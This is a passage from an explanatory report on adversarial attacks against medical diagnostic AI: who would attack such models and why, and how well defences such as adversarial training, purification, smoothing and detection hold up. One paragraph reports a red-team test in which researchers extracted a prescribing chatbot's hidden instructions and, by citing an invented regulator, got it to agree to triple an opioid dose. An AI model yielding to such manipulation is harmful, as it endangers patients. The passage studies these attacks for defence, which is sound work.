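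**Human confirmation** can catch that error, because injected text leaves the tumour visible. The radiologist has to read the scan itself, preferably before seeing the model's answer. Checking only whether the report sounds plausible would not reveal a missing tumour, and a hospital would lose the protection if it sent radiologists only the scans with reported tumours. In surgery, Zhang and colleagues do not consider watching the video display a sufficient safeguard, because staff may mistake a false readout for a real one. None of these experiments measured how often a clinician would have corrected the model, and a patient who consults a chatbot at home has no clinician to correct it.

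## Who would attack a diagnostic model and why

The experiments described so far show that researchers can mislead diagnostic models, but not that anyone else would want to. The best-known argument for expecting real attacks comes from Samuel Finlayson, then an MD–PhD student at Harvard and MIT, and his co-authors. They first presented it to computer scientists in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) presented it to doctors and policymakers in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*.

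The attacker Finlayson has in mind wants money rather than a patient's death. "There's way more effective ways to kill a person," he remarks in Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019).

### The argument from incentives

The argument has four premises:

1. Payments and approvals depend on diagnoses.
2. Insurers and regulators will increasingly use algorithms to check those diagnoses.
3. Some of the parties involved gain if the algorithm gives a particular answer.
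4. The same parties often control the algorithm's input.

If all four hold, someone has both a reason and an opportunity to alter the input.

The main example is a US dermatologist, who typically earns a fee for each procedure. The 2018 paper cites one in Florida who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. Suppose an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a model confirms from a photograph that it is a melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist might send a photograph of another patient's melanoma, but the insurer's software can catch this by comparing the photograph with the patient's earlier ones and searching for the same skin under other names. These checks are possible because skin photographs, like retinal images and X-rays, are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A photograph of the patient's own mole, altered slightly to fool the model,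 passes both checks. If the dermatologist alters only photographs of borderline cases, a human reviewer cannot settle the diagnosis either, because experts disagree about such cases.

The other main example is a company testing a cancer drug. Regulators sometimes accept a measurement from scans, such as the amount of tumour visible in the chest, as evidence that a drug works. If software took that measurement, the company could alter the scans made after treatment so that the tumours seemed to shrink. The 2018 paper cites an estimate of $1.67 billion for the median revenue of a cancer drug four years after approval. Finlayson and colleagues add that some companies might "adjust" a borderline result because they believe the product saves lives.

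Other parties could also want the model to give a false answer. The table combines motives that Finlayson and colleagues describe with those in the survey by Chang and colleagues.

| Who | Answer they want | What they control |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor who earns a fee per procedure | Disease | The image and the patient's record |
| Company testing a drug | Improvement after treatment | Scans and sensor readings from the trial |
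| Insurer that must pay for confirmed disease | No disease | Images that pass through its systems |
| Doctor whose patient needs an opioid | Low risk of misuse | Codes and wording in the record |
| Patient | No disease, to avoid stigma, or disease, to move up a surgical waiting list | Questionnaire answers and home measurements |

### How well the premises hold

The best-supported premise is that money depends on diagnoses, and not only for doctors who earn a fee per procedure. *Data mining application to healthcare fraud detection* describes hospital payment by diagnosis group, in which a hospital's payment depends on the diagnoses and treatments it records. The hospital can then gain from upcoding, which means recording a more expensive diagnosis or treatment than the real one. According to *Procedure code overutilization detection from healthcare claims using unsupervised deep learning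 methods*, estimates of US healthcare fraud range from 3% of spending, or more than $100 billion in 2019, to 10%, or almost $400 billion. The wide range indicates that fraud is hard to measure, but even the lower figure is large. Chang and colleagues cite US charges against 193 defendants, 76 of them medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in losses.

The premise about algorithms holds for billing codes, which US insurers already screen with machine learning, but for images it was a prediction. Sam Finlayson's *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (March 2019) calls attacks on imaging systems hypothetical because he could not find an insurer or regulator that used image software for approvals. Practice may have changed since. Until an insurer uses such software, a dishonest dermatologist has no model to mislead, and the Florida dermatologist's fraud did not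 require altered photographs.

Attackers differ in how much control they have over a model's input. The dermatologist takes and sends the photograph, so he or she doesn't need to break into anything. Patients control what they tell a doctor or a chatbot, and Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which fake patients with scripted histories mislead software that takes notes during visits. An insurer has little access to a hospital's model, and Chang and colleagues expect it to need an accomplice. An outsider who wants to alter a hospital scan must first get into the network, as the *CT-GAN* researchers did in their authorised test.

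Whether such attacks already happen depends on the definition. In his FAQ, Finlayson counts any data crafted to influence a model, which makes upcoding an attack on the insurer's software, though "a fairly boring one". Under the narrower definition, in which the correct answer stays the same, a false billing code is ordinary falsification. An example in the *Science* article comes closer to meeting that definition. The Endocrine Society, a US medical association, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the component diseases of metabolic syndrome, such as high blood pressure, rather than for the syndrome itself, because insurers tend to reject the combination of obesity and metabolic syndrome. Every submitted code is true and the patient's condition is the same, but the insurer's decision changes.

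### Objections

**A clinician who looks at the image may see that the model is wrong**, because small computed changes leave the finding visible. This weakens the case for concern wherever a radiologist reads every scan. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* describes chest X-ray software, available in half of England's NHS trusts, as a "second pair of eyes" for radiologists. An attacker who suppressed the software's findings would remove that second check, but not the radiologist's own reading.

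The objection fails in the dermatologist's case because the clinician who looks at the image is the attacker. The insurer would have installed the software because it did not trust that clinician's judgement.

Human readers also offer less protection against forged findings. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study in which 17 radiologists from 12 hospitals viewed 264 X-rays, half of them produced by AI. Before they knew the study's purpose, 41% of the radiologists noticed the AI-generated images. Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. The study's leader, Mickael Tordjman, cites lawsuits over fabricated fractures as one danger. A claimant in such a lawsuit gains from a particular diagnosis and may supply the image, so the incentive to cheat exists even if no algorithm makes the diagnosis.

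**Inside a hospital, someone able to alter an image could often alter the report more easily.** An intruder with sufficient access could change the report, the flag or the operating threshold without computing an adversarial image, and a doctor who reads only the report would believe it. The insurer's case is different because the dermatologist already writes the report, and the insurer asks for the image as independent evidence.

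Even there, easier methods exist. The *Science* article notes that rotating an image to a particular angle can be enough to mislead a model, and a dermatologist is free to hold the camera at any angle. Finlayson expects many doctors to be reluctant to send another patient's image but comfortable choosing the most favourable of several genuine ones. Selective photography is therefore the most plausible attack on an insurer's model, though few of the laboratory experiments resemble it. A signature or hash from the camera would not expose selective photography, because nobody alters the file.

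Criminals have so far preferred ransomware because it works on any hospital and leads directly to a payment. *Poisoned pixels, phishing, prompt injection* (Behrends, 2026) describes how a single phishing email forced a health service back to pen and paper for months. Data theft also has lasting consequences. *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that another English hospital trust has confirmed the theft of its patients' data in the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, a laboratory company. Chang and colleagues note that criminals also use known flaws in PACS software to deploy ransomware. An intruder who reaches the image archive could alter scans, but ransomware is an easier way to make money.

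Criminals might also extort a hospital by claiming to have altered a few of its hundreds of thousands of scans, though this is speculation. A hospital with good backups can restore files that criminals encrypt, but if this claim were credible, the hospital would have to check every scan. The threat would work only on a hospital with no trustworthy copies or hashes to compare the scans against, and the criminals would have to prove their claim.

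Finlayson concedes much of this objection. He thinks people are unlikely to use adversarial examples to hurt patients, and compares them to attacks on pacemakers, which had been possible for more than a decade though few people had wanted to carry them out.

### Software that acts before or without a human reader

The objections are much weaker when software acts on its own answer. Triage software does this to a limited extent by changing the order in which radiologists read scans. In April 2018 the FDA announced the first image software that could make a diagnosis without a clinician's input. It detects eye disease caused by diabetes. The 2018 paper describes a hypothetical ophthalmologist who attaches an adversarial patch to the camera lens so that a third party's software finds disease in every patient. The file would be exactly as the camera recorded it, and the recipient might not have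 anyone look at it.

A more recent case involves prescriptions rather than diagnosis. *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Doctronic, a US start-up, was the first company to get a state's approval to renew prescriptions autonomously with AI. The company said tens of thousands of patients in Utah could use the system in its first year, and its founders hoped to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics (Fortune, 2026).

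The security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's chatbot in January 2026, shortly after the pilot began. MedCity News (2026) reports that Mindgard's researchers got the chatbot to disclose and rewrite its hidden instructions. After they cited an invented regulator, the chatbot said it would triple the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that, according to Mindgard, it alerted Doctronic in January but the flaws were still there in March.

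Axios describes the system Mindgard tested as the one behind Utah's refill service, but Doctronic and the state's AI office say it was Doctronic's public chatbot. The test therefore does not establish that anyone could have obtained a false prescription. Still, a patient who wants more opioids has a strong motive and writes the chatbot's input, so this case comes closer to meeting the premises than the hospital examples do. If the software can also send the prescription, the remaining safeguard is the pharmacist or a fixed rule about which drugs the software may renew.

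### The record of real attacks

Reports of attacks on medical AI mix three kinds of event. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers mislead a model under conditions they control, and no patient depends on the answer. The experiments on altered scans and forged tumours described earlier were all laboratory demonstrations. A disclosed vulnerability is a weakness in a real product that someone has found and reported, such as the flaw behind the IntelePACS recall or Mindgard's findings. In an actual incident, an attacker interferes with a system in use. The Synnovis attack was an actual incident, but it targeted a laboratory company's computers and data, not a model's answers.

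Incident databases do not always separate real attacks from research. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the study with the 17 radiologists, in *AI-Generated Deepfake X-Rays Deceive Radiologists and AI Systems* (2026), although it took place under research conditions. Counting the entries in such a database without reading them will overstate the number of attacks.

In October 2026, searches of the web, news sites and PubMed, an index of medical research, found no confirmed adversarial attack on a diagnostic model in clinical use. The searches did not cover databases of medical device reports or AI incidents. The only claim they found was in AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes a "confirmed" attack on chest X-ray software at an unnamed NHS trust in the east of England. It claims that over about six weeks, someone used a compromised account to add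 the same faint pattern to between 340 and 400 images as they passed from the PACS to the model, so that the model missed findings.

There are good reasons not to count this story as an incident. The article names no trust, manufacturer or author. Two further web searches and a news search found no confirmation from a trust, a regulator or the press. The site's news feed contains eight items dated 14 to 22 May 2026, all without named authors, and the NHS story is not among them. The account is also inconsistent. The attack reportedly produced confident negative answers, which would push the scores towards 0, yet the manufacturer reportedly noticed an unusual number of scores in the middle of the range. The attack is technically possible, but anyone familiar with the published research could have invented the story.

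### How likely an attack is

The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence than it looks. Ransomware attackers have to reveal themselves to demand money, but someone who alters a few scans has good reason to stay silent, and the result looks like an ordinary model error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hospitals recognise one such attack in 20 and that one recognised attack in five becomes public. Each attack then has a 1% chance of entering the public record, and after 100 attacks there would still be a 37% chance that none had. The public record is also hard to search. According to the UK government, a commission led by NHS doctors has recommended that the public be able to easily look up adverse incidents for each AI device.

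The motives and effort involved allow a rough ranking of attacks by likelihood, but not a reliable estimate of their probabilities. Ransomware is the most likely attack on a hospital that uses diagnostic AI, and it can shut down the model along with the hospital's other systems. Manipulated billing records are already common. Selectively chosen or rotated photographs become likely once an insurer pays based on a model's answer. A computed change to a hospital scan, made to harm a particular patient, is the least likely.

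Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle to attackers. Akinci D'Antonoli points out in AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* that prompt injection requires no technical skills. AI agents also weaken the assumption that breaking into a network takes rare expertise. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation, as AFP reported in *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). But AI agents do not give criminals a reason to alter a scan when encrypting the archive pays better.

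Finlayson does not consider adversarial attacks the main danger of medical AI ("Nowhere close!"). He worries more about models being used on patients unlike those in their training data, or learning misleading patterns. For a given product, he suggests asking whether the people who send in the data want something different from those who run the model. When a hospital runs a head-CT model on its own patients, both groups usually want the same thing, and ordinary network security deserves most of the budget. An insurer that bases payments on a model's output should expect people to tailor their images to the model.

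## Keeping the model's answer right under attack

Signatures and access controls can keep an attacker away from a scan. If they fail, a model that still gives the right answer on the altered scan offers the patient some protection. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates the aim of answering correctly from detection. A detector rejects scans it recognises as altered, which prevents a false answer but leaves the patient without any answer from the model.

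### Robust accuracy

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the perturbation budget ε:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

For each of the n images, the term after the sum is 1 if the model h gives the correct label y under every allowed change δ, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy. It also can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows.

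Nobody can try every change, so researchers usually report accuracy under a particular attack, which is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 scans correctly without an attack, 600 under FGSM and 450 under PGD. Its robust accuracy is at most 45%, and a better attack might lower that figure. If a mathematical proof shows that no allowed change can alter the model's answer on 300 of the correctly classified scans, robust accuracy is at least 30%.

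A model can have high robust accuracy and still be useless. In the invented example of 1,000 head CTs, of which 100 show a bleed, a model that always answers "no bleed" has an ordinary accuracy of 90%. Its robust accuracy is also 90%, since no change to the scan affects its answer, but it misses every bleed. A maker should therefore report sensitivity and specificity under attack along with robust accuracy.

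### Attacks that take the defence into account

Without a test against an adaptive attack, a defence can look strong only because it disrupts the standard attack.

This can happen with the linear model from the discussion of pixel changes, which gave a scan with a bleed a logit of 2 until a coordinated change of one grey level lowered it to −1.9. Suppose the maker adds a step that rounds every pixel down to a multiple of 16 grey levels. A tiny change to a pixel now almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow and leaves the image unchanged, so the model appears perfectly protected in the test.

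The original one-level change still works, however. If the pixel values are evenly spread, it pushes about one pixel in 16 (3,136 of the 50,176) across a rounding border. Each of these jumps by 16 grey levels in the harmful direction, and together they lower the logit by 3,136 × 16 × 0.02/255, or about 3.9, as before. The rounding hid the gradient but gave no protection, so a proper test would replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

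Defences that use randomness can also mislead a test. If the software adds new noise to every scan, a gradient computed for one draw of the noise may not fit the next. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this but takes more computation.

*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that early defences that hid the gradient stopped only weak attackers, citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) write that stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that lacked a proof of robustness.

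An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step. A white-box attack should also do at least as much damage as a black-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. If the weaker attack does more damage, or if accuracy rises with the attack budget, the stronger attack has probably failed to find the model's weaknesses.

### Adversarial training

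Adversarial training changes the model itself. It combines the attacker's search for the largest loss with the search for good parameters θ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(h_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is ordinary training to reduce the average loss on the images that search produces. For each batch of training images, the algorithm attacks the current network, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. This all happens before deployment, so it doesn't slow inference, but a hospital can't add it to a product it has already bought.

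Dong and colleagues measured how adversarial training affects accuracy on Messidor, a collection of 1,200 retinal photographs. They used two labels, kept 240 images for testing, and attacked the models with AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks. The table shows the models' accuracy. PGD training is the basic method, and HAT and MART are variants of it.

| | No attack | Budget 1/255 | Budget 8/255 |
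|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.3% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 58.8% | 57.5% | 42.1% |
| HAT | 62.5% | 56.7% | 20.0% |
| MART | 55.0% | 54.6% | 49.2% |

MART's accuracy hardly changes under attack, but it is only about 55%, little better than guessing between two labels. PGD training lowers accuracy on unaltered images by 12.5 percentage points, or 30 more errors among the 240, and raises it by 42.1 points on images attacked with the larger budget. It produces more correct answers overall only if attackers alter more than about 23% of the images. Attacks on hospital scans are surely much rarer than that, so PGD training is worthwhile only where one successful attack would do far more harm than an ordinary error.

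The effect of these defenses on ordinary accuracy varies widely between tasks. On skin images with two labels, PGD training lowered accuracy from 64.9% to 61.2%, while HAT raised it to 68.6%. *Decorrelative network architecture* reported a drop from 83.8% to 83.4% for an ensemble of networks that read single-lead ECGs with four labels. For 12-lead ECGs with nine labels, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 58.4%, probably because the networks were too small to learn both the task and resistance to attack.

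Adversarial training did not lower the AUC on unattacked chest X-rays. It was 0.710 with ordinary training, 0.714 after adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 and 0.736 with 4/255. Dong and colleagues suggest that small changes to the images act as additional training examples. But training with 8/255 gave only limited protection. The AUC was 0.671 under a PGD attack with a budget of 1/255 and 0.355, which is worse than guessing, under one with 8/255.

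Larger networks were more accurate under attack after adversarial training. With four grades of retinopathy, a Wide-ResNet kept an accuracy of 41.5% under AutoAttack after PGD training, compared with 24.2% for the much smaller MobileNetV2. With ordinary training, both fell to 0%. For adversarially trained models, these results are evidence against the suggestion by Ma and colleagues that medical models are vulnerable because their networks are too large for the task.

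These tests are fairly convincing because adversarial training adds no separate step that could hide the gradient, so an ordinary white-box attack already accounts for the defence. On the retinal images, accuracy was 43.8% under an attack that uses no gradient, close to the 43.3% under PGD. The results cover only small changes spread over the image, not patches or forged findings.

Protection may also weaken at another hospital. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained a chest X-ray version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, and tested it on three collections not used in its training. With the best of three methods, the AUC under PGD attack was 0.694 on CheXpert, 0.541 on ChestX-ray14 and 0.505 on PadChest. The PadChest result is about the same as guessing, although they conclude that the robustness carries over well.

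Adversarial training can also make a model miss faint lesions. If the budget is large enough to erase a lesion, as with the faint lung nodule described earlier, the network learns to ignore it.

### Filters, compression and purification

The software can clean each image before the model processes it, which avoids retraining and works with a model already in use. However, the cleaning step cannot distinguish small details added by an attacker from those that come from the patient.

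Suppose the software reduces a chest X-ray 36 cm wide to 224 pixels across. Each pixel then represents 1.6 mm, and a calcified nodule 3 mm wide fills about two by two pixels. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. In a three-by-three neighbourhood, the nodule fills at most four of the nine pixels, so the middle value always comes from the surrounding lung and the filter erases the nodule.

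Compression carries a similar risk because it saves space by discarding fine detail. Losing that detail matters more in medical images because a lesion may occupy only a few pixels, whereas neighbouring pixels in an everyday photograph are largely redundant (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021, *MedRDF*).

Filtering alone also gives little protection. Xu and colleagues put a median filter in front of a ResNet-18 that distinguished COVID-19, other viral pneumonia and healthy lungs on X-rays. Accuracy stayed at 94.4% without an attack. With perturbations limited to 8/255, a one-step attack reduced it to 35.2% and a 100-step PGD attack reduced it to 0%. The unchanged accuracy without an attack doesn't show that the filter is safe for small nodules, because pneumonia usually affects larger areas of the lung.

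Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report much better results for skin images. They combined adversarial training with compression, median filtering and another denoising step, and state that this blocked 72% of altered inputs but reduced ordinary accuracy by 3%. This claim deserves little weight because their description of the experiment covers only poisoned training data. They give no budget or number of steps for attacks at inference, so readers can't judge how strong those attacks were.

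An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and rebuilds it. If it learns to rebuild the original from an altered copy, it can serve as a denoiser with only one extra network pass. Ashraf, Siddiqi and Farooq (2024), in *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning*, tested one on children's chest X-rays. PGD lowered the accuracy of their pneumonia models by up to 67%, and the autoencoder raised it again by up to 16%. Even if both figures came from the same test, most of the damage would remain. An adaptive attacker could also compute the gradient through the autoencoder and classifier together, and the abstract does not mention testing against this.

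Diffusion-based purification cleans a scan with an image generator instead of a filter. The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic images by removing noise in many small steps. The software first adds enough random noise to the scan to mask the attacker's changes, then runs the diffusion model to remove the noise. Where the noise has destroyed detail, the model fills in whatever is typical of its training images.

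More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the patient's anatomy. Suppose the nodule's four pixels are each 0.1 brighter than the lung, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. The nodule's strength, measured by the L2 norm, is 0.1 × √4, or 0.2, which is less than the standard deviation of the noise. Given one noisy image with the nodule and one without, even an ideal reader who knew where to look would pick the one with the nodule only about 71% of the time. A shadow of the same brightness over 400 pixels has a strength of 2, and the same reader would pick correctly almost every time.

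If most training images show no nodule, the diffusion model will usually replace this one with healthy lung. The result resembles CT-GAN's removal of nodules, except that here the defence causes it. A hospital would therefore need to test purification on scans with small lesions before using it, and to measure the delay, since each denoising step is another pass through a large network. Computing the gradient through the many random steps also takes a lot of computation, so a test that uses shortcuts to compute it can overstate the protection.

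### MedRDF and voting over noisy copies

MedRDF, a framework by Xu and colleagues, makes thousands of copies of a scan and adds different random noise to each. It denoises the copies, runs the existing model on each and returns the most common label. If the counts for the top two labels are too close, it gives no answer. An altered image often lies in a small region of inputs that the model mislabels, so most of the noisy copies should fall outside it.

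In the main experiment, the software turned random pixels black or white (salt-and-pepper noise) and then applied a median filter. The researchers used 10,000 copies and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-18.

| | No attack | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, model alone | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Chest X-rays, MedRDF | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Skin images, model alone | 74.1% | 0.0% |
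| Skin images, MedRDF | 69.0% | 64.1% |

The delay depends on the number of copies. Processing an X-ray took 3.8 seconds with 10,000 copies and 0.1 seconds with 100. Using the smaller number lowered accuracy under a seven-step PGD attack only from 93.2% to 92.2%. At the same speeds, a CT scan of 300 slices would take 30 seconds with 100 copies and 19 minutes with 10,000, which is too long for software that is supposed to move a bleed to the top of the worklist.

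Xu and colleagues reject compression because it can erase small lesions, but their median filter could do the same. Their tests on skin images cannot show this problem, because the researchers used copies reduced from 600 by 450 pixels to 28 by 28, which had already lost most small details.

The reported accuracy under attack is too high to be credible. The X-ray model scored 93.2% under seven-step PGD, better than its 91.2% without an attack. A single-step attack reduced accuracy to 84.6% and black-box attacks reduced it to about 87%, both lower than under 100 steps of PGD. With slightly more noise, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 77.4% without an attack to 89.4% under an attack with a budget of 16/255. Attacks optimized against the defended model should not give such results. The most likely explanation is that the researchers computed the white-box attacks on the original network, without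 the noise, the filter and the vote. If so, the reported 89.6% is an upper limit, and an adaptive attack might reduce accuracy considerably.

MedRDF's statistical guarantee limits only the chance that the vote among the random copies produces a different winner from the one that infinitely many copies would produce. It doesn't establish how far an attacker would have to change the image to alter that winner.

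### Networks trained to fail differently

An ensemble averages the answers of several networks. Averaging gives little protection against attack if all the networks rely on the same fragile patterns, because an attack on one then also works on the others. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* describes two ways to make three ECG networks differ. In decorrelation, training penalises a network if the features it extracts resemble those of the networks trained before it. In Fourier partitioning, the first network receives the whole signal and the other two receive different frequency bands.

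The researchers attacked single-lead ECGs with PGD, using five times the budget that Han and colleagues had used to mislead a single network. They also measured how often the ensemble marked its wrong answers as uncertain, averaged over all uncertainty thresholds.

| | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD | Wrong answers marked uncertain, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 83.8% | 2.8% | 16% |
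| Decorrelation and partitioning | 85.6% | 5.6% | 68% |
| Adversarial training | 83.4% | 53.3% | 23% |

The combined method failed to keep the answer right. On 12-lead ECGs under the weakest attack, its accuracy was 24.4%, lower than the ordinary ensemble's 33.0%. Its benefit is that its networks give different answers when they are wrong, so the software can refer the recording to a clinician.

The method did not reduce ordinary accuracy on either dataset. Since the first network always receives the complete signal, the filters can't remove a sign of disease from the whole ensemble. Each network took nearly six hours to train without decorrelation, which added about ten minutes. At inference, the software has to run three networks instead of one, but this causes little delay if they run in parallel.

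The attack was partly adaptive, because it had full access to all three networks and targeted them in turn. However, it took only 20 steps, or about seven per network, and aimed only for a wrong diagnosis. The 68% result has not been tested against an attack that also tries to make the three networks agree on the wrong answer, which would lower the measured uncertainty.

### Defences against patches

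Most of these defences assume that the attacker changes each pixel only slightly, which is not true of an adversarial patch. *Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) combines a filter with derandomised smoothing, in which a vision transformer classifies many partial views of the image and the most common label becomes the answer. In one version, each view shows only a narrow vertical band, so a patch can influence only the views whose band overlaps it.

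Suppose an image is 224 pixels wide, each band is 19 pixels wide, and a patch covering 1% of the image is about 22 pixels wide. The patch can touch 40 of the 224 possible bands, or 18%. In the worst case, the votes from all 40 bands switch from the correct label to a rival. If the correct label leads by more than 36 percentage points, the patch can't change the result, whatever it contains. Four such patches spread across the width could touch 160 bands, and then no lead would be large enough to guarantee the result.

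Filtered-ViT filters the image to weaken the patches before the vote. For each pixel, the filter picks the value that best fits its neighbours, giving more weight to neighbours that are close, similar in colour and important to the transformer. It repeats this with windows of three, five and seven pixels and favours the result that fits best. On ImageNet with four patches of 1% each, Khanal and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 31.2% for Smoothed-ViT, an earlier method without the filter. With a single 4% patch, the difference was much smaller (36.7% and 35.3%).

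On ImageNet, the reported accuracy on unaltered images falls from 85.1% with one patch to 79.8% with four, although it should not depend on the attack. The filter can also undermine the guarantee of the vote. It spreads a patch's influence a few pixels beyond the patch's edge. It is also guided by the transformer's attention, which depends on the whole image, so an adaptive attacker could design a patch that misdirects the filter elsewhere in the image.

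The medical part of the study uses two images with natural artefacts and no adversarial patches. An ordinary vision transformer misidentified a pacemaker as a lung mass in 74% of trials, and Filtered-ViT did so in 36%. On a brain MRI with a dark spot caused by a magnetic distortion, Filtered-ViT reduced false reports of small bleeds from 85% to 58%.

Neither case tests Khanal and colleagues' conclusion that the filter preserves diagnostic content. They describe it as suppressing bright structures with sharp edges, which also describes a calcified nodule. On the MRI, a small real bleed looks much like the artefact that the filter weakened. A fair test would measure how many real nodules and bleeds the model finds after filtering. They also state that the filter adds little computation but give no running times.

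### The guarantee of randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing also takes a vote over noisy copies, but it comes with a proof that holds against every attacker, including an adaptive one. The noise must be Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel. If f is the original model, the smoothed model g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \underset{c}{\arg\max}\; P(f(x+\eta) = c), \qquad \eta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

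Suppose the winning label for a scan is "bleed", with probability at least p. The attacker adds a change δ to the scan, which shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ without changing its shape. The proof bounds how far the probability of "bleed" can fall.

Nothing is known about f except that the images it labels "bleed" make up at least a share p of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues show that, in the worst case, these images fill everything on one side of a flat border at right angles to δ, and the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards the border. Only the distance in that direction then matters. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The border lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original scan. After a change of length ‖δ‖₂, the probability of "bleed" is still at least

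$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

"Bleed" keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half, which means the expression in the brackets must be positive. Solving for the length of the change gives

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius R is about 0.58. This allows a change of 148 grey levels to one pixel, or 15 grey levels to each of 100 pixels.

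If an attacker changes every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by one grey level, the change has a length of √50,176/255, or 0.88. The certificate does not cover this change, because its limit of 0.58 allows only two thirds of a grey level per pixel when spread over the whole image. Yet a budget of one grey level was enough to reduce the accuracy of three medical models to almost zero. At a length of 0.88, the formula guarantees "bleed" a probability of only 12%. The attack might still fail, because a real model is rarely as bad as the worst case, but the certificate can't rule out success.

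The software has to estimate p from a sample of noisy copies. If all copies get the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001 to the power of 1/n, where n is the number of copies. That gives a radius of 0.37 for 100 copies and 0.80 for 10,000. To certify a length of 0.88, the software would need about 31,000 copies, all with the same label. The guarantee therefore takes time to compute, and sampling leaves a small chance that it is wrong.

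A certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that are both correctly classified and certified. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 1.0, the figures were 37% and 57%. These results come from everyday photographs and do not show how a diagnostic model would perform.

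The radius is useful only if the model can classify noisy images accurately. In the MedRDF experiments, one network's accuracy on chest X-rays with Gaussian noise and no denoiser was 28.2%, both without an attack and under every attack. Applying a median filter after the noise raised its accuracy without an attack to 88.6%. The proof holds for any model f, so a maker can treat the filter as part of f and still calculate a valid radius.

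The certificate covers only changes whose L2 length is below R. Rotating a photograph, adding a large patch or forging a tumour can easily exceed R. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions of the method that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes, and mentions a series of negative results on the method.

For small lesions, a large certified radius can be a bad sign. Two X-rays that differ only by the four-pixel nodule are a distance of 0.2 apart. If the smoothed model labels both correctly, its answer must change somewhere between them, so their certified radii can add up to at most 0.2. A radius of 0.58 on either image would prove that the model gives both the same label and is wrong about one of them.

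At a higher resolution of 448 by 448 pixels, the same nodule covers 16 pixels and removing it is a change of length 0.4, so the model can tolerate twice as much noise and still detect it. But changing every pixel by one grey level also doubles in length, to 1.76, so the certificate comes no closer to covering that attack.

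## Detecting an attacked input

If an attack makes a model give the wrong answer, the software may still detect the altered scan and withhold the answer. The radiologist then reads the scan without the model, which is safer than reading it next to a false "no bleed".

### Accepting or refusing a scan

A detector decides whether to accept or refuse an input, which is a separate decision from the diagnosis. Most detectors score how suspicious an input is and refuse it if the score is above a threshold, so they can be evaluated with the same measures as diagnostic software. The detection rate is the share of altered scans that the detector refuses, and the false alarm rate is the share of genuine scans that it refuses.

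Refusing genuine scans does harm even if nobody attacks the hospital. In the invented example of 1,000 head CTs, the software flags 90 of the 100 bleeds. A detector that refuses 3% of genuine scans at random would remove about three of those flags.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, therefore counts a refused genuine image as an error. The resulting measure is a version of robust accuracy for systems that may refuse:

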